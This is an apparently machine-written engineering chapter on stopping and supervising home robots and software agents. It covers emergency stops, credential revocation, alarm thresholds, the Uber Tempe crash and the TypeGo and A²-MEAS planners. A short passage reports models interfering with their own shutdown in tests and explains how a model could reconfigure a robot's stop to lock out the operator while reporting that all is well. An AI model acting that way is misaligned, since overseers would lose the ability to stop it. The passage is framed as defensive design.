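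Boston Dynamics nevertheless decided against locking the joints of Spot's arm. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), an emergency or protective stop is a category 0 stop in which the 8 kg arm collapses. A stiff arm could flail as the robot goes down, or the robot could land on locked joints and fail to reach a stable position. The stop function responds within 200 ms, but where the arm ends up is unpredictable, and the manual tells operators to assume at least 1.2 m in front and behind and 2 m to each side. A wheeled robot doesn't go down when its power is cut, so the reasons for a limp arm mostly disappear and brakes make more sense. (The manual prohibits using Spot's arm in homes or for personal care, so it serves here only as an example of engineering.)

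A gripper that opens when it loses power drops the pan it is holding. One that stays closed keeps hold of the pan, but it would also keep hold of a person's wrist. For comparison, Spot's gripper can squeeze with 130 N at the tip, about the weight of 13 kg. For the home robot, a reasonable compromise is a gripper that stays closed and has a hand-operated release lever that works without power. Someone whose wrist is caught should be able to reach the lever with their other hand.

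An emergency stop can harm a person who is in contact with the robot, whether the arm locks or goes limp. If the arm has pressed someone against the kitchen counter, locking the brakes keeps the pressure on her. If she is leaning on the arm to get up from a chair, she falls when it goes limp. One remedy is to combine a brake with a clutch, so that the joint holds until the force reaches a certain limit and then slips. Spot's arm has mechanical clutches in all joints except the gripper's, but it has no locking joints.

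However, the clutch may have no suitable setting. If the person puts 300 N on the arm when she stands up, and a squeeze of 150 N could injure her, any clutch that holds firmly enough to support her can also hurt her. A better emergency stop can't solve this, so the designer has to rule out using the robot as a support and give her a grab rail instead.

Letting the language model choose the gentlest stop in these cases would add its delays and possible errors to the emergency stop. The choice can instead be made simple enough for the safety circuit. On the home robot, one button could start a category 1 stop in which the base brakes and the arm's brakes engage within, say, 600 ms, after which the power is cut regardless. Spot takes three to four seconds to sit down, which would be a long time for someone with a finger caught in a joint. A frightened person should not have to choose between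 one button for a gentle stop and another for an immediate one.

### The standard for robots that balance

Existing standards leave a gap for robots that need power to stay upright. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

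ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition depends on the hazard rather than the robot's shape, so it includes two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. Its requirements can still change a good deal, and a public enquiry draft normally comes next.

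In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (February 2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. She named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards it has to address. Mint's July 2026 report also gives mid-2028 as the publication date.

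Once published, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it explicitly excludes household robots, among others. For these, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482, whose second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. According to ISO, the new edition considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. A second part of ISO 25785, on integrating balancing robots into particular applications, is to follow.

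### Stopping a software agent

A software agent affects the world through accounts, network connections and programs rather than motors. Removing an account, connection or program stops some of the agent's effects.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | New requests to that account, from any machine | Requests already accepted; work on local files; other accounts |
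| Cutting network access | New traffic from that machine | Work on local files; copies elsewhere; orders already sent |
| Killing processes | Computation on that machine | Programs the agent started separately; scheduled jobs; copies elsewhere |

For a software agent, revoking credentials is the closest equivalent to cutting a robot's motor power, because the email service or bank then refuses the agent's requests whatever its program computes. Summer Yue stopped her OpenClaw agent by running across her house to the computer and killing its processes, which worked because the agent ran only on that computer. Reaching one computer would not have been enough to stop an agent running on several rented servers.

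Revoking an agent's access can be slow. Many services issue an access token, a kind of temporary pass, and some accept it until it expires without checking whether the user has since withdrawn permission. If the token remains valid for another hour, an agent that deletes one email a second can delete 3,600 more. A service that checks permission at every request would let through at most the deletion already in progress. Anyone who relies on revocation should therefore measure how long it takes, as a robot's manufacturer measures its stopping distance.

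Servers often run a supervisor program that restarts crashed processes, and it may treat a deliberate kill as a crash and restart the agent. The emergency stop therefore has to disable the supervisor and the agent's scheduled wake-ups as well as the agent itself.

An emergency stop can leave a transaction half finished. A single database normally undoes the incomplete changes, but nothing does this automatically across several services. If the home robot's software pays the pharmacy and is stopped before it books a courier to bring the medicine, the person is charged but doesn't receive the medicine.

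A connection that breaks just after the payment request has gone out is worse, because the software can't determine whether the pharmacy received it. Sending the request again might pay the pharmacy twice. The usual precautions are to record each step before attempting it and to give every request a unique number, so that the pharmacy can recognise a repeat. After the stop, a person or a separate recovery program can compare the record with the accounts and either finish the order or ask for a refund. The stopped agent shouldn't do this, because its judgement may be why it was stopped.

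A software stop can also give a program limited time to finish. Broadcom's *ShutdownActionSettings* documents this for virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). In a recovery, the management software asks the virtual machine to shut down in an orderly way, waits for a set time of up to 3,599 seconds, and then forces it off. An administrator can also skip the request and switch the machine off directly. The sequence resembles a category 1 stop, and the time limit involves the same compromise as on a robot. An agent may need ten seconds to complete a payment, but an hour is too long if it is emptying an inbox.

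An agent that can start other agents or rent computing time may be running in more places than its owner remembers. Each running copy should have its own entry in a central list, and all copies should get their credentials from one source, so that the owner can revoke them all with a single action. This does not stop a copy that uses a different account, so the owner also has to revoke every password and key that the agent could read, not only those provided for the task.

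Stopping software can also cause harm. If the same agent sends the medicine reminders, revoking all its access at six in the evening prevents the reminder for the eight o'clock tablets from being sent. An ordinary scheduled program could send the reminders from a separate account that the stop doesn't affect, and tell the daughter that the agent is off.

Models controlling robots have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must work whatever the model does, and the model must be unable to change it. On Spot, this would mean denying the model permission to configure the stop. The client code includes a function that replaces the current configuration with one that has a single endpoint. While the motors are off, a program with that permission could remove the operator's tablet from the list of endpoints, register itself, and then keep reporting that all is well, though the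 physical button would still work. On the home robot, the planning software should be able to read the state of the stop and perhaps trigger it, but the credentials for changing its timeouts or endpoints should be kept on another computer, in an account the agent cannot use.

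## Fast sensing and reflexes

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger, but most of the time the home robot has to notice people in its way without help. This involves three activities that are often all called "sensing". The robot updates an estimate of the world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It detects yes-or-no conditions, such as whether somebody is closer than 60 cm. It responds to some of these conditions by reflex, for instance by braking without waiting for the language model.

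Estimation, detection and response can each fail while the other two work. The distance may be accurate but the threshold too low, or the robot may detect the person correctly while its software prevents it from braking. They also need different amounts of authority. Updating an estimate doesn't move the robot, so it can run all the time. A detection does harm only through the responses attached to it, and one detection can have several, each requiring its own amount of evidence. The home robot might slow down after one suspicious reading but stop only after three.

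A reflex can be a fixed rule or a trained network, and it does not have to run at the same rate as the motors. TypeGo, a robot system that plans while acting, runs its reflex layer at 100 Hz.

### Sampling and filtering

A sensor measures at intervals, and a short event can fall between two measurements. If a hand passes in front of a camera for 60 ms and the camera takes an image every 100 ms, the camera misses four out of ten such movements. A distance sensor that measures every 20 ms gets three readings of the same hand.

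Faster sampling helps only while the rest of the system keeps up. *Delay Optimal Event Detection on Ad Hoc Wireless Sensor Networks* (2011) simulated ten sensors that shared a radio network. More frequent samples shortened the time needed for a decision but lengthened the queue of messages. Total delay was shortest at about one sample per sensor every 34 time slots. Close to the limit of one every 28 slots, queueing delay cancelled the gain.

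Readings are also noisy, so most systems filter them. A common filter moves the estimate *x* part of the way towards each new reading *z*:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + *α*(*z* − *x*<sub>old</sub>)

With *α* = 0.2, the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward each new reading. If the errors of successive readings are independent, this cuts their typical size to a third, say from 3 cm to 1 cm. However, when a person approaches steadily, the estimate lags four readings behind. At 50 readings a second that is 80 ms, and at a closing speed of 1.5 m/s the person is 12 cm nearer than the estimate. A single wild reading can also distort the estimate badly. If the sensor returns 0 m when the hall is clear for 3 m, the estimate drops by 60 cm. Taking the median of the last three readings removes a lone outlier completely and adds a lag of only one reading.

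### Quick alarms and false alarms

An alarm here means that the detector declares a condition present, even if nobody is notified. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026) counts an event as detected only if the first alarm comes during the event and within a deadline. A later alarm counts as a miss. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with finding broken sensors, counts a miss only if the alarm never comes, and reports the average delay separately. This suits repair work, where a late alarm is still useful, but under the same rule a robot that detected every person two seconds after hitting them would have no misses.

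A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) proposes comparing any detector with one that ignores the data and raises alarms at random. Suppose such a random detector runs 50 times a second on the home robot and raises an alarm in 1% of its runs. It can run 19 times before the 383 ms deadline in the doorway example, so it would "detect" 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup> = 17% of the people who step out. It would also raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

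Lowering a detector's threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. Requiring *k* detections in a row instead of one reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose the obstacle loop takes *f* = 50 readings a second from the simple distance sensor, and each reading falsely indicates an obstacle with probability *p* = 1%. A false alarm begins when *k* false readings follow a correct one, so the average rate is *f*(1 − *p*)*p*<sup>*k*</sup> per second. The last column shows how much a gap closing at 1.5 m/s shrinks during the added delay.

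| Detections required in a row | False alarms on average | Added delay, at least | Gap shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 a minute | 0 ms | 0 cm |
| 2 | 18 an hour | 20 ms | 3 cm |
| 3 | 1 every 5.6 hours | 40 ms | 6 cm |
| 4 | 1 every 23 days | 60 ms | 9 cm |
| 5 | 1 every 6.4 years | 80 ms | 12 cm |

Requiring one more consecutive reading adds 20 ms of delay and makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. The delay is a little longer in practice, because the sensor sometimes misses a person who is there and the count starts again. If the sensor detects the person in 90% of readings, getting three in a row takes 74 ms on average instead of 60.

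The whole table depends on false readings being independent, meaning that one false reading doesn't make the next more likely. False readings caused by sunlight on a polished floor aren't independent. Suppose 1% of all readings are still false, but after a false reading the next one has a 90% chance of being false. Requiring five in a row then gives about two false alarms a minute, instead of one in six years.

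This error is easy to make with the camera because the obstacle loop uses each camera result five times. A single bad image could therefore satisfy a rule that required detections in five consecutive runs of the loop. Counting separate images would be sound, but each further image adds 100 ms. Even the faster detector from the doorway example would miss its deadline if it needed a second image.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested software that listens through a phone for signs of distress. One volunteer's phone raised 25 false alarms in 18.5 hours, but only 3 remained once the software ignored repeats within 30 minutes. If the 25 had been spread at random, the same rule would have left roughly 13 to 15. The rule cut another volunteer's false alarms over 13.5 hours from 1,197 to 14.

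On hospital monitors, too, waiting longer reduces alarms only gradually. A review, *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), cites a study of 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients, in which a delay of 2 seconds would have removed 25% of the alarms and one of 5 seconds 49%. Each further second would therefore have removed about 13% of the remaining alarms, far less than a hundredfold reduction per reading. Some of the alarms removed may have been real but brief. In intensive care, a delay of 14 seconds halved the false alarms. That delay is acceptable to a nurse for many readings but too long for a robot in a hall.

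Pausing after an alarm, as the phone software does, suits responses that are annoying to repeat, such as messages. Pausing is dangerous for braking, because a second person may step out in the meantime. When errors come in bursts, adding a second sensor with different weaknesses usually helps more than waiting. According to the same review, checking heart-rhythm alarms against the patient's blood pressure suppressed 47% of them on average across 447 patient records. The home robot could check its optical distance sensor against ultrasound, which sunlight doesn't affect. But if it brakes only when both sensors agree, it can't brake for anyone once either one fails.

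The number of detections to require before acting depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) makes this argument for attacks on physical systems, where the damage grows while the attack goes unnoticed. For the home robot, an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds and a late one may break someone's hip, so two or three readings are probably enough for braking. Calling an ambulance should require much more confirmation, even if the same sensor triggers it.

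### Helix 02

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, has divided its control software into three layers that run at different rates. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes them as follows.

| Layer | Rate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 0, a network with 10 million parameters | 1 kHz | State of the joints and motion of the robot's base | Commands to the actuators, for balance and contact |
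| System 1, a visuomotor policy (from images to movement) | 200 Hz | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, state of the joints | Target positions for all joints |
| System 2, a reasoning model | Slower; no figure given | Scenes and spoken or written language | Goals for System 1, as lists of numbers |

Figure's *Helix*, which covers the earlier, upper-body-only version, explains how such layers avoid waiting for each other. System 2 ran in the background at 7 to 9 Hz and kept overwriting a goal in shared memory. System 1 ran as a separate process and used the latest goal, so with System 2 at 8 Hz, it ran about 25 times on each goal. Albus used similar buffers for his planners. Figure also trained System 1 on goals that were as out of date as they would be on the real robot, so it learned to work with the delay.

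System 0 supplies the learned reflexes. If the robot stumbles or a cupboard door pushes back, System 0 can adjust the joints long before System 2 has processed another image. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, entirely in simulation, and says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the company's demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. Figure believes this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed on its own.

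The company did not publish error rates for this demonstration or say how many attempts the video took, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The dishes were plastic, and it was unclear how the robot would manage in a differently arranged kitchen.

Figure has since been more open about its results. It reported that the newer Helix 2.5, presented in September 2026, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to complete the whole task, and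 any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The 183 failures could therefore include anything from a crooked towel to a movement that somebody had to stop, a difference that matters more for safety than the overall success rate.

Figure writes that System 0 makes the robot move "smoothly, safely, and stably". Good balance makes a humanoid less dangerous, but System 0 is not a safety function, which has to detect a specified hazard and bring the machine to a safe state with known reliability. System 0 receives only joint states and base motion, so it can't detect a person. A child holding the robot's arm registers only as an unexpected load, and System 0 may well push against that load to keep the robot upright.

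Its reliability is also unknown. Performance level c, the minimum for an emergency stop, allows at most three dangerous failures per million hours. If the failure rate is constant and a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*T*. Showing level c by testing alone would therefore take a million hours without a dangerous failure, or 114 years for a single robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours during a pilot at BMW. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, we could only be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in about 400 hours. BMW used additional safety barriers and partitions.

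The network is hard to verify, but more than 100,000 lines of hand-written balance code would be too. With either design, designers usually add a separate, much simpler stop circuit, though on a humanoid it has to account for the robot falling when it stops.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The lidar listed in the table measures distances with laser light.

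| Time before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar: a vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar: an unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 72 km/h | A bicycle, first still, then travelling along the next lane | None |
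| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Unchanged | Audible alert; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman 4.4 seconds before the system recognised an emergency. During that time, the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

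Detection was therefore late, and the system then delayed its braking reflex. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the hazard remained afterwards, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed, provided that this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

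Uber used the suppression because it reasonably feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute these to false braking, but they suggest that a needless emergency stop in traffic might lead to a rear-end collision. The suppression was a way to require confirmation, like the rows of detections in the earlier table, but at this speed the car travelled about 19 m during each second of waiting.

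The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals. Another reason was that the brake module had no rule for choosing between two competing braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although this assumed ideal sensors.

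A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second suppression would not have been enough to prevent the death.

| Braking | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 63 km/h |
| From 1.2 s before impact, within Uber's limits of the time | About 56 km/h |
| The same, with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | About 37 km/h |
| A moderate 3 m/s² from 2.7 s before impact, with the old jerk limit | About 40 km/h |

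With the old jerk limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. Moderate braking that began 1.5 seconds earlier would have achieved nearly as much as hard braking at the last moment. The car would also have arrived about half a second later, and the woman might have walked another 70 cm by then.

So the fast loop should probably have been allowed to slow the car moderately, without confirmation, for any object near the car's path that it could track but not identify. It should probably also have been allowed to brake fully once it had recognised a likely collision, even if the collision was no longer avoidable. Neither requires permission to swerve, which can endanger other people. Slowing for every uncertain object could make the car crawl through a city and irritate the drivers behind it, but they can cope with moderate braking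 much better than with an emergency stop, and an operator would have noticed the braking.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. She was streaming a video and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would likely have had time to react. The agency accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. In an emergency, the design relied on the operator to notice the danger unaided, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

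When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften a collision, and kept an object's history when its classification changed. It had also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, so Volvo's system could stay on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber saw no increase in false alarms afterwards. The tests ran at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so they can't show how often the new system would have braked unnecessarily at 72 km/h.

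### Event watchers in software agents

A software agent can also have a fast loop. An event watcher is a small program that reads an agent's actions and incoming events as they occur, and flags certain conditions or pauses the agent. It does not plan. On an inbox agent, for example, it might suspend the permission to delete after ten deletions in a minute. Such a rule needs no language model and runs in milliseconds. It could have limited the deletions in the OpenClaw inbox incident to about ten.

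The same alarm trade-off applies when delay is counted in events instead of milliseconds. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes alarm systems for business processes, such as claim handling, in which a model estimates the probability of a bad outcome after each event. The basic version raises an alarm as soon as the probability exceeds a threshold. A delayed version waits until the probability has stayed above the threshold for *κ* events in a row, which makes it less sensitive to fluctuating predictions. The threshold and *κ* are tuned together. With *κ* = 5, an agent that deletes one email at a time would delete four more after the probability first exceeds the threshold before the alarm could go off.

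Independence is an even worse assumption for agents than for distance sensors. An agent that has misunderstood its task produces one suspicious action after another, but so does an agent deleting 400 newsletters as instructed, and waiting for more deletions won't separate the two cases. The watcher can separate them with a simple lookup, checking each deletion against a list of emails the user has approved for deletion. If the watcher sits between the agent and the email service, it can hold the first unapproved deletion before it takes effect.

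Pausing usually does much less harm in software than in a car. Leaving an inbox untidy for another ten minutes harms nobody, so the watcher can pause the agent on weak evidence. Pausing partway through a transaction, such as the pharmacy order, is riskier, so the watcher should let the transaction finish first unless the next step might do serious harm.

The watcher may flag an event for the agent's next pass, hold an action or pause the agent, but it should not choose a substitute action or resume the work. Choosing a substitute would require the same context and slow model that the agent uses, and the account would then have two planners. Whether to also send flags to a person is a separate decision, because each false alarm takes some of that person's attention.

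## Planning while the system is already acting

Deliberation chooses goals, plans and next actions, usually with a language model. It is slower than the reflex that brakes the home robot in front of a person or the event watcher that holds back a deletion, but neither of those chooses what to do next. In the plain agent loop, the robot stands still while the model deliberates. If the model takes 1.25 s to choose a step and the robot takes 3 s to carry it out, the robot spends 29% of every errand waiting.

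A queue can remove most of this waiting. While the robot carries out one step, the model prepares later ones and adds them to the queue. As long as a step takes longer to carry out than to plan, the next one is ready in time. (With very short steps, such as a nod that takes half a second, the robot soon empties the queue and has to wait for the model again.)

However, queued steps can become outdated. If the queue holds three steps and each takes 3 s, the model plans each step 9 s before it runs. By then, somebody may have closed the door the robot is about to drive through. The planner can therefore attach a condition to each step, which the robot checks against a fresh observation just before starting that step. For example, the robot drives through the door if it is open and otherwise asks for help. This check catches only changes the planner anticipated. To handle other changes, the model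 can reconsider the whole plan in the background while the robot continues the current step.

Similar methods work for much shorter movements. A trained policy can predict an action chunk, a batch of motor commands for the next second or two, so the robot doesn't need a new prediction for every command.

### TypeGo on a robot dog

*TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) combines queued steps, conditions and background revision in software for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The software manages the robot's legs and loudspeaker much as an operating system manages a printer shared by several programs.

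| Layer | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| S3, scheduler | Every 2 s (0.5 Hz) | Starts, pauses and ends tasks, using a language model |
| S2, task decomposer | Every 2 s (0.5 Hz) | Splits a task into subtasks, then keeps or revises the list |
| S1, action planner | When an event calls for it, such as a step leaving the queue | Keeps up to three steps in a queue and carries them out |
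| S0, reflex layer | Every 10 ms (100 Hz) | Checks a list of conditions and triggers fixed responses |

Each task has its own S1 and S2, while S3 and S0 serve the whole robot. The four layers run as independent loops, so S1 can keep the robot walking while S2 waits for an answer from its model.

Below them, a component called the Skill Kernel controls which tasks can use the robot's body. Only one task at a time can control the legs, and the kernel rejects any other task that tries to use them. Several tasks can share the loudspeaker, but their sounds are queued. Skills that need neither, such as memory lookup, can run in parallel. A task keeps control of the legs between movements because a later step, such as taking a photograph after a walk, may require the robot to stand still.

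Developers write and verify all the skills, and the language models only choose among them. Most skills can stop partway within a fixed time, but a few, such as standing up, always run to the end.

Users write reflexes in ordinary language, for example that the robot should step back half a metre when anything in front of it is closer than 20 cm. A language model translates each reflex in advance into two Python functions, one for the condition and one for the response. At run time, S0 only executes these functions, so it reacts without waiting for a model.

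### From a command to the legs

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the command to find an apple and report to the user, and to take a picture of any ball seen on the way. It passes through the layers as follows:

1. S3 creates a record for the task, with its plan, history and status, and starts an S1 and an S2 for it.
2. A separate fast model immediately picks a first action, such as standing up, before any plan exists.
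3. S2 splits the command into two subtasks, each with a test for completion. The first ends when the robot has found the apple or has nowhere left to search, and the second when it has seen the user and spoken to them. S2 also lists a standing event, which is that the robot should take a picture if it sees a ball.
4. While the robot is still standing up, S1 adds two more steps to the queue. The first is to search for the apple. The second has two branches: approach the apple if it is visible, and otherwise move on.
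5. The kernel reserves the legs for this task. Before each step, S1 checks which branch matches the current scene and calls the corresponding skill.
6. Every two seconds, S2 compares its list of subtasks with what has happened so far, and revises it if necessary.

If a ball rolls past, S1 interrupts the running skill and records the event, and its planner processes the image in its next cycle. This takes a model call, so the ball may be gone by then. If someone steps in front of the robot, 15 cm away, S0 pauses the task, makes the robot step back, and then lets the task continue. Both events interrupt the search, but only the second has a prepared response that needs no planning.

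### Which interrupted tasks resume

TypeGo resumes an interrupted task after a reflex or a detour that S3 started on its own. For example, if S3's guidelines allow it to pause a task that isn't urgent to engage with a person nearby, it might interrupt a search for a ball, have the robot play with someone who walks in, and then return to the search. A new instruction from the user ends the old task unless the user asks the robot to resume it.

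A single priority number couldn't express this, because it determines which task controls the legs but not whether the other task should resume afterwards. Still, the rule works badly for some errands. If the person stops the home robot while it is bringing her tea and asks for her walking frame, she probably still wants the tea, and the robot also needs somewhere to put the cup.

Taken literally, the rule would end the search even when the user only asks how many places the robot has explored. In the tests, the robot handled that question while it kept searching, because it did not need its legs to answer.

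### TypeGo against two simpler planners

Chen and colleagues compared TypeGo with two planners that used the same skills. ReAct, a version of the plain agent loop, plans one action at a time. Plan-and-execute has the model write a complete plan, then carries it out without observing its surroundings again. Each planner attempted each task ten times. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

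| | TypeGo | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn around and face the person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Step back, turn left twice, nod three times | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the hallway; the path is blocked, so report failure | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Find a chair in the hallway and photograph it | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Look for a ball, walk up to it and bark twice | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Time to first action | 0.87 s | 1.46 s | 3.27 s |
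| Average wait between steps | 0.62 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Total time, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Tokens, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

TypeGo was faster than ReAct but hardly more successful, with 44 successes out of 50 against 42. Plan-and-execute had 39. It fell behind mainly on the blocked path, where it never detected the obstacle and stalled, and that gap is far too large to be chance (p < 0.001 against TypeGo in Fisher's exact test). Plan-and-execute did better than the other two on the chair task because its plan sent the robot to the hallway first, while they stopped to inspect chairs already in view. But with only ten attempts each, nine successes against six could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.3).

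Time to first action slightly overstates TypeGo's advantage, because its first action came from GPT-OSS-120B on a fast hosting service, while both rival systems used GPT-5.4 throughout. ReAct could have used the faster model for its first step too. In about 40% of cases, TypeGo's first action didn't match the plan that followed. A home robot could give quick feedback by saying "coming", which would be better than setting off in what may be the wrong direction.

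The wait between steps fell by half, so even with the queue, the system still had to wait for part of the planning. To do this, TypeGo used about three times as many tokens as ReAct and about twenty times as many as plan-and-execute.

Chen and colleagues also interrupted the ball search in three ways. When the user told the robot to stop, check its left side and then resume, the two activities took 1.42 s longer than they would have separately. S1 spent about 1.2 s of this refilling its queue, because it had to plan the next steps from scratch. The question about explored places added 0.15 s, and a reflex that avoided a person added 0.05 s beyond the half-second movement itself. These last two figures are very rough, because the search alone took 34.8 s on average with a standard deviation of 2.2 s, which with ten runs gives the comparison a standard error of about 0.9 s.

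### Reflexes over Wi-Fi

TypeGo's reflex layer responds to sensor readings and runs as part of the planning software, so it is not an emergency stop. That software ran on a laptop connected to the robot over Wi-Fi, and if the connection drops, the reflex layer can't send commands to the legs.

It isn't a reliable protective stop either. S0 checks its conditions every 10 ms, but its latency also includes the sensor's own delay, two trips over Wi-Fi and the time the robot takes to respond. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the last 20 cm in 125 ms, and a single network delay can last that long. The response in the example is also a movement, so the robot may hit someone behind it when it steps back half a metre from the person in front.

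Reflexes written in ordinary language are still useful for tasks that can tolerate a brief delay, such as keeping a little more distance from a visitor. An older person or her daughter could add one without writing code, as long as a separate safety function on the robot handles collisions.

### A²-MEAS and its action chunks

A chunked policy faces the same trade-off as a step queue, but on a scale of about a second. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, describes A²-MEAS, a system that combines such a policy with a slower language model. In its main configuration, the policy predicts 50 motor commands at a time, to be executed at 30 a second. The robot executes at most 32 of them, takes new images, and replaces the rest with a fresh prediction. By the 32nd command, the images behind the prediction are more than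 a second old. Executing only eight at a time would cut this to about a quarter of a second, but the policy would have to run four times as often.

A²-MEAS waits for each new chunk, so chunking makes pauses less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. To overlap prediction with movement, the robot would have to request the next chunk early. For example, if a prediction took 200 ms, the robot could request it after the 26th command and carry out the remaining six in the meantime. It would then skip the first six commands of the new chunk, because their scheduled times would have passed. Figure handles a related delay in its Helix robots by training the fast layer on goals that are slightly out of date.

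The slower model, MetaBrain, intervenes when something appears to have gone wrong. The system pauses the remaining commands and looks for the cause, for instance by checking whether an object moves with the gripper or has slipped. If the evidence is insufficient, it looks again instead of treating the answer as no. MetaBrain then describes how the next attempt should differ, and a small additional network, the adapter, uses this description to change the policy's movements.

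Before the robot carries out a correction, the software checks that the evidence is still current, the joints can make the movement and the path is clear. If the scene has changed, the software gathers new evidence and generates a new correction. Each incident is limited to three physical retries and 60 seconds, after which the system stops trying.

On 100 simulated household tasks with ten attempts each, the policies alone completed 40.6% of attempts, and the full system completed 45.4%. The developers reported these results themselves and selected the records from several batches of evaluations. On the organisers' hidden test set, the gain was much smaller, from 30.95% to 32.05%. A memory limit had forced the developers to replace MetaBrain's 27-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one, and the smaller model sometimes interrupted the robot needlessly.

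In a test on a real robot making coffee, the trials began after the robot had failed to grasp the paper filter and moved back.

| What the robot did after the failed grasp | Put the filter on the cup | Removed the used filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tried again with the same policy | 14 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Tried again with the adapter | 94 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Repeating a failed movement rarely works, so a fast loop can retry forever without making progress. But this version of the adapter took only current observations and up to 64 earlier states as input, not MetaBrain's instructions, so the result is better evidence for using the history of a failure than for adding a language model.

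A better correction layer also depends on a policy that is good enough to correct. In separate tests on a real robot, without high-level help, the policy completed 58% of attempts across 12 tabletop tasks. It succeeded in only 4 of 20 attempts at fetching eye drops or medicine and putting them back, a task the home robot would have to do every day.

### A navigator that deliberates only when stuck

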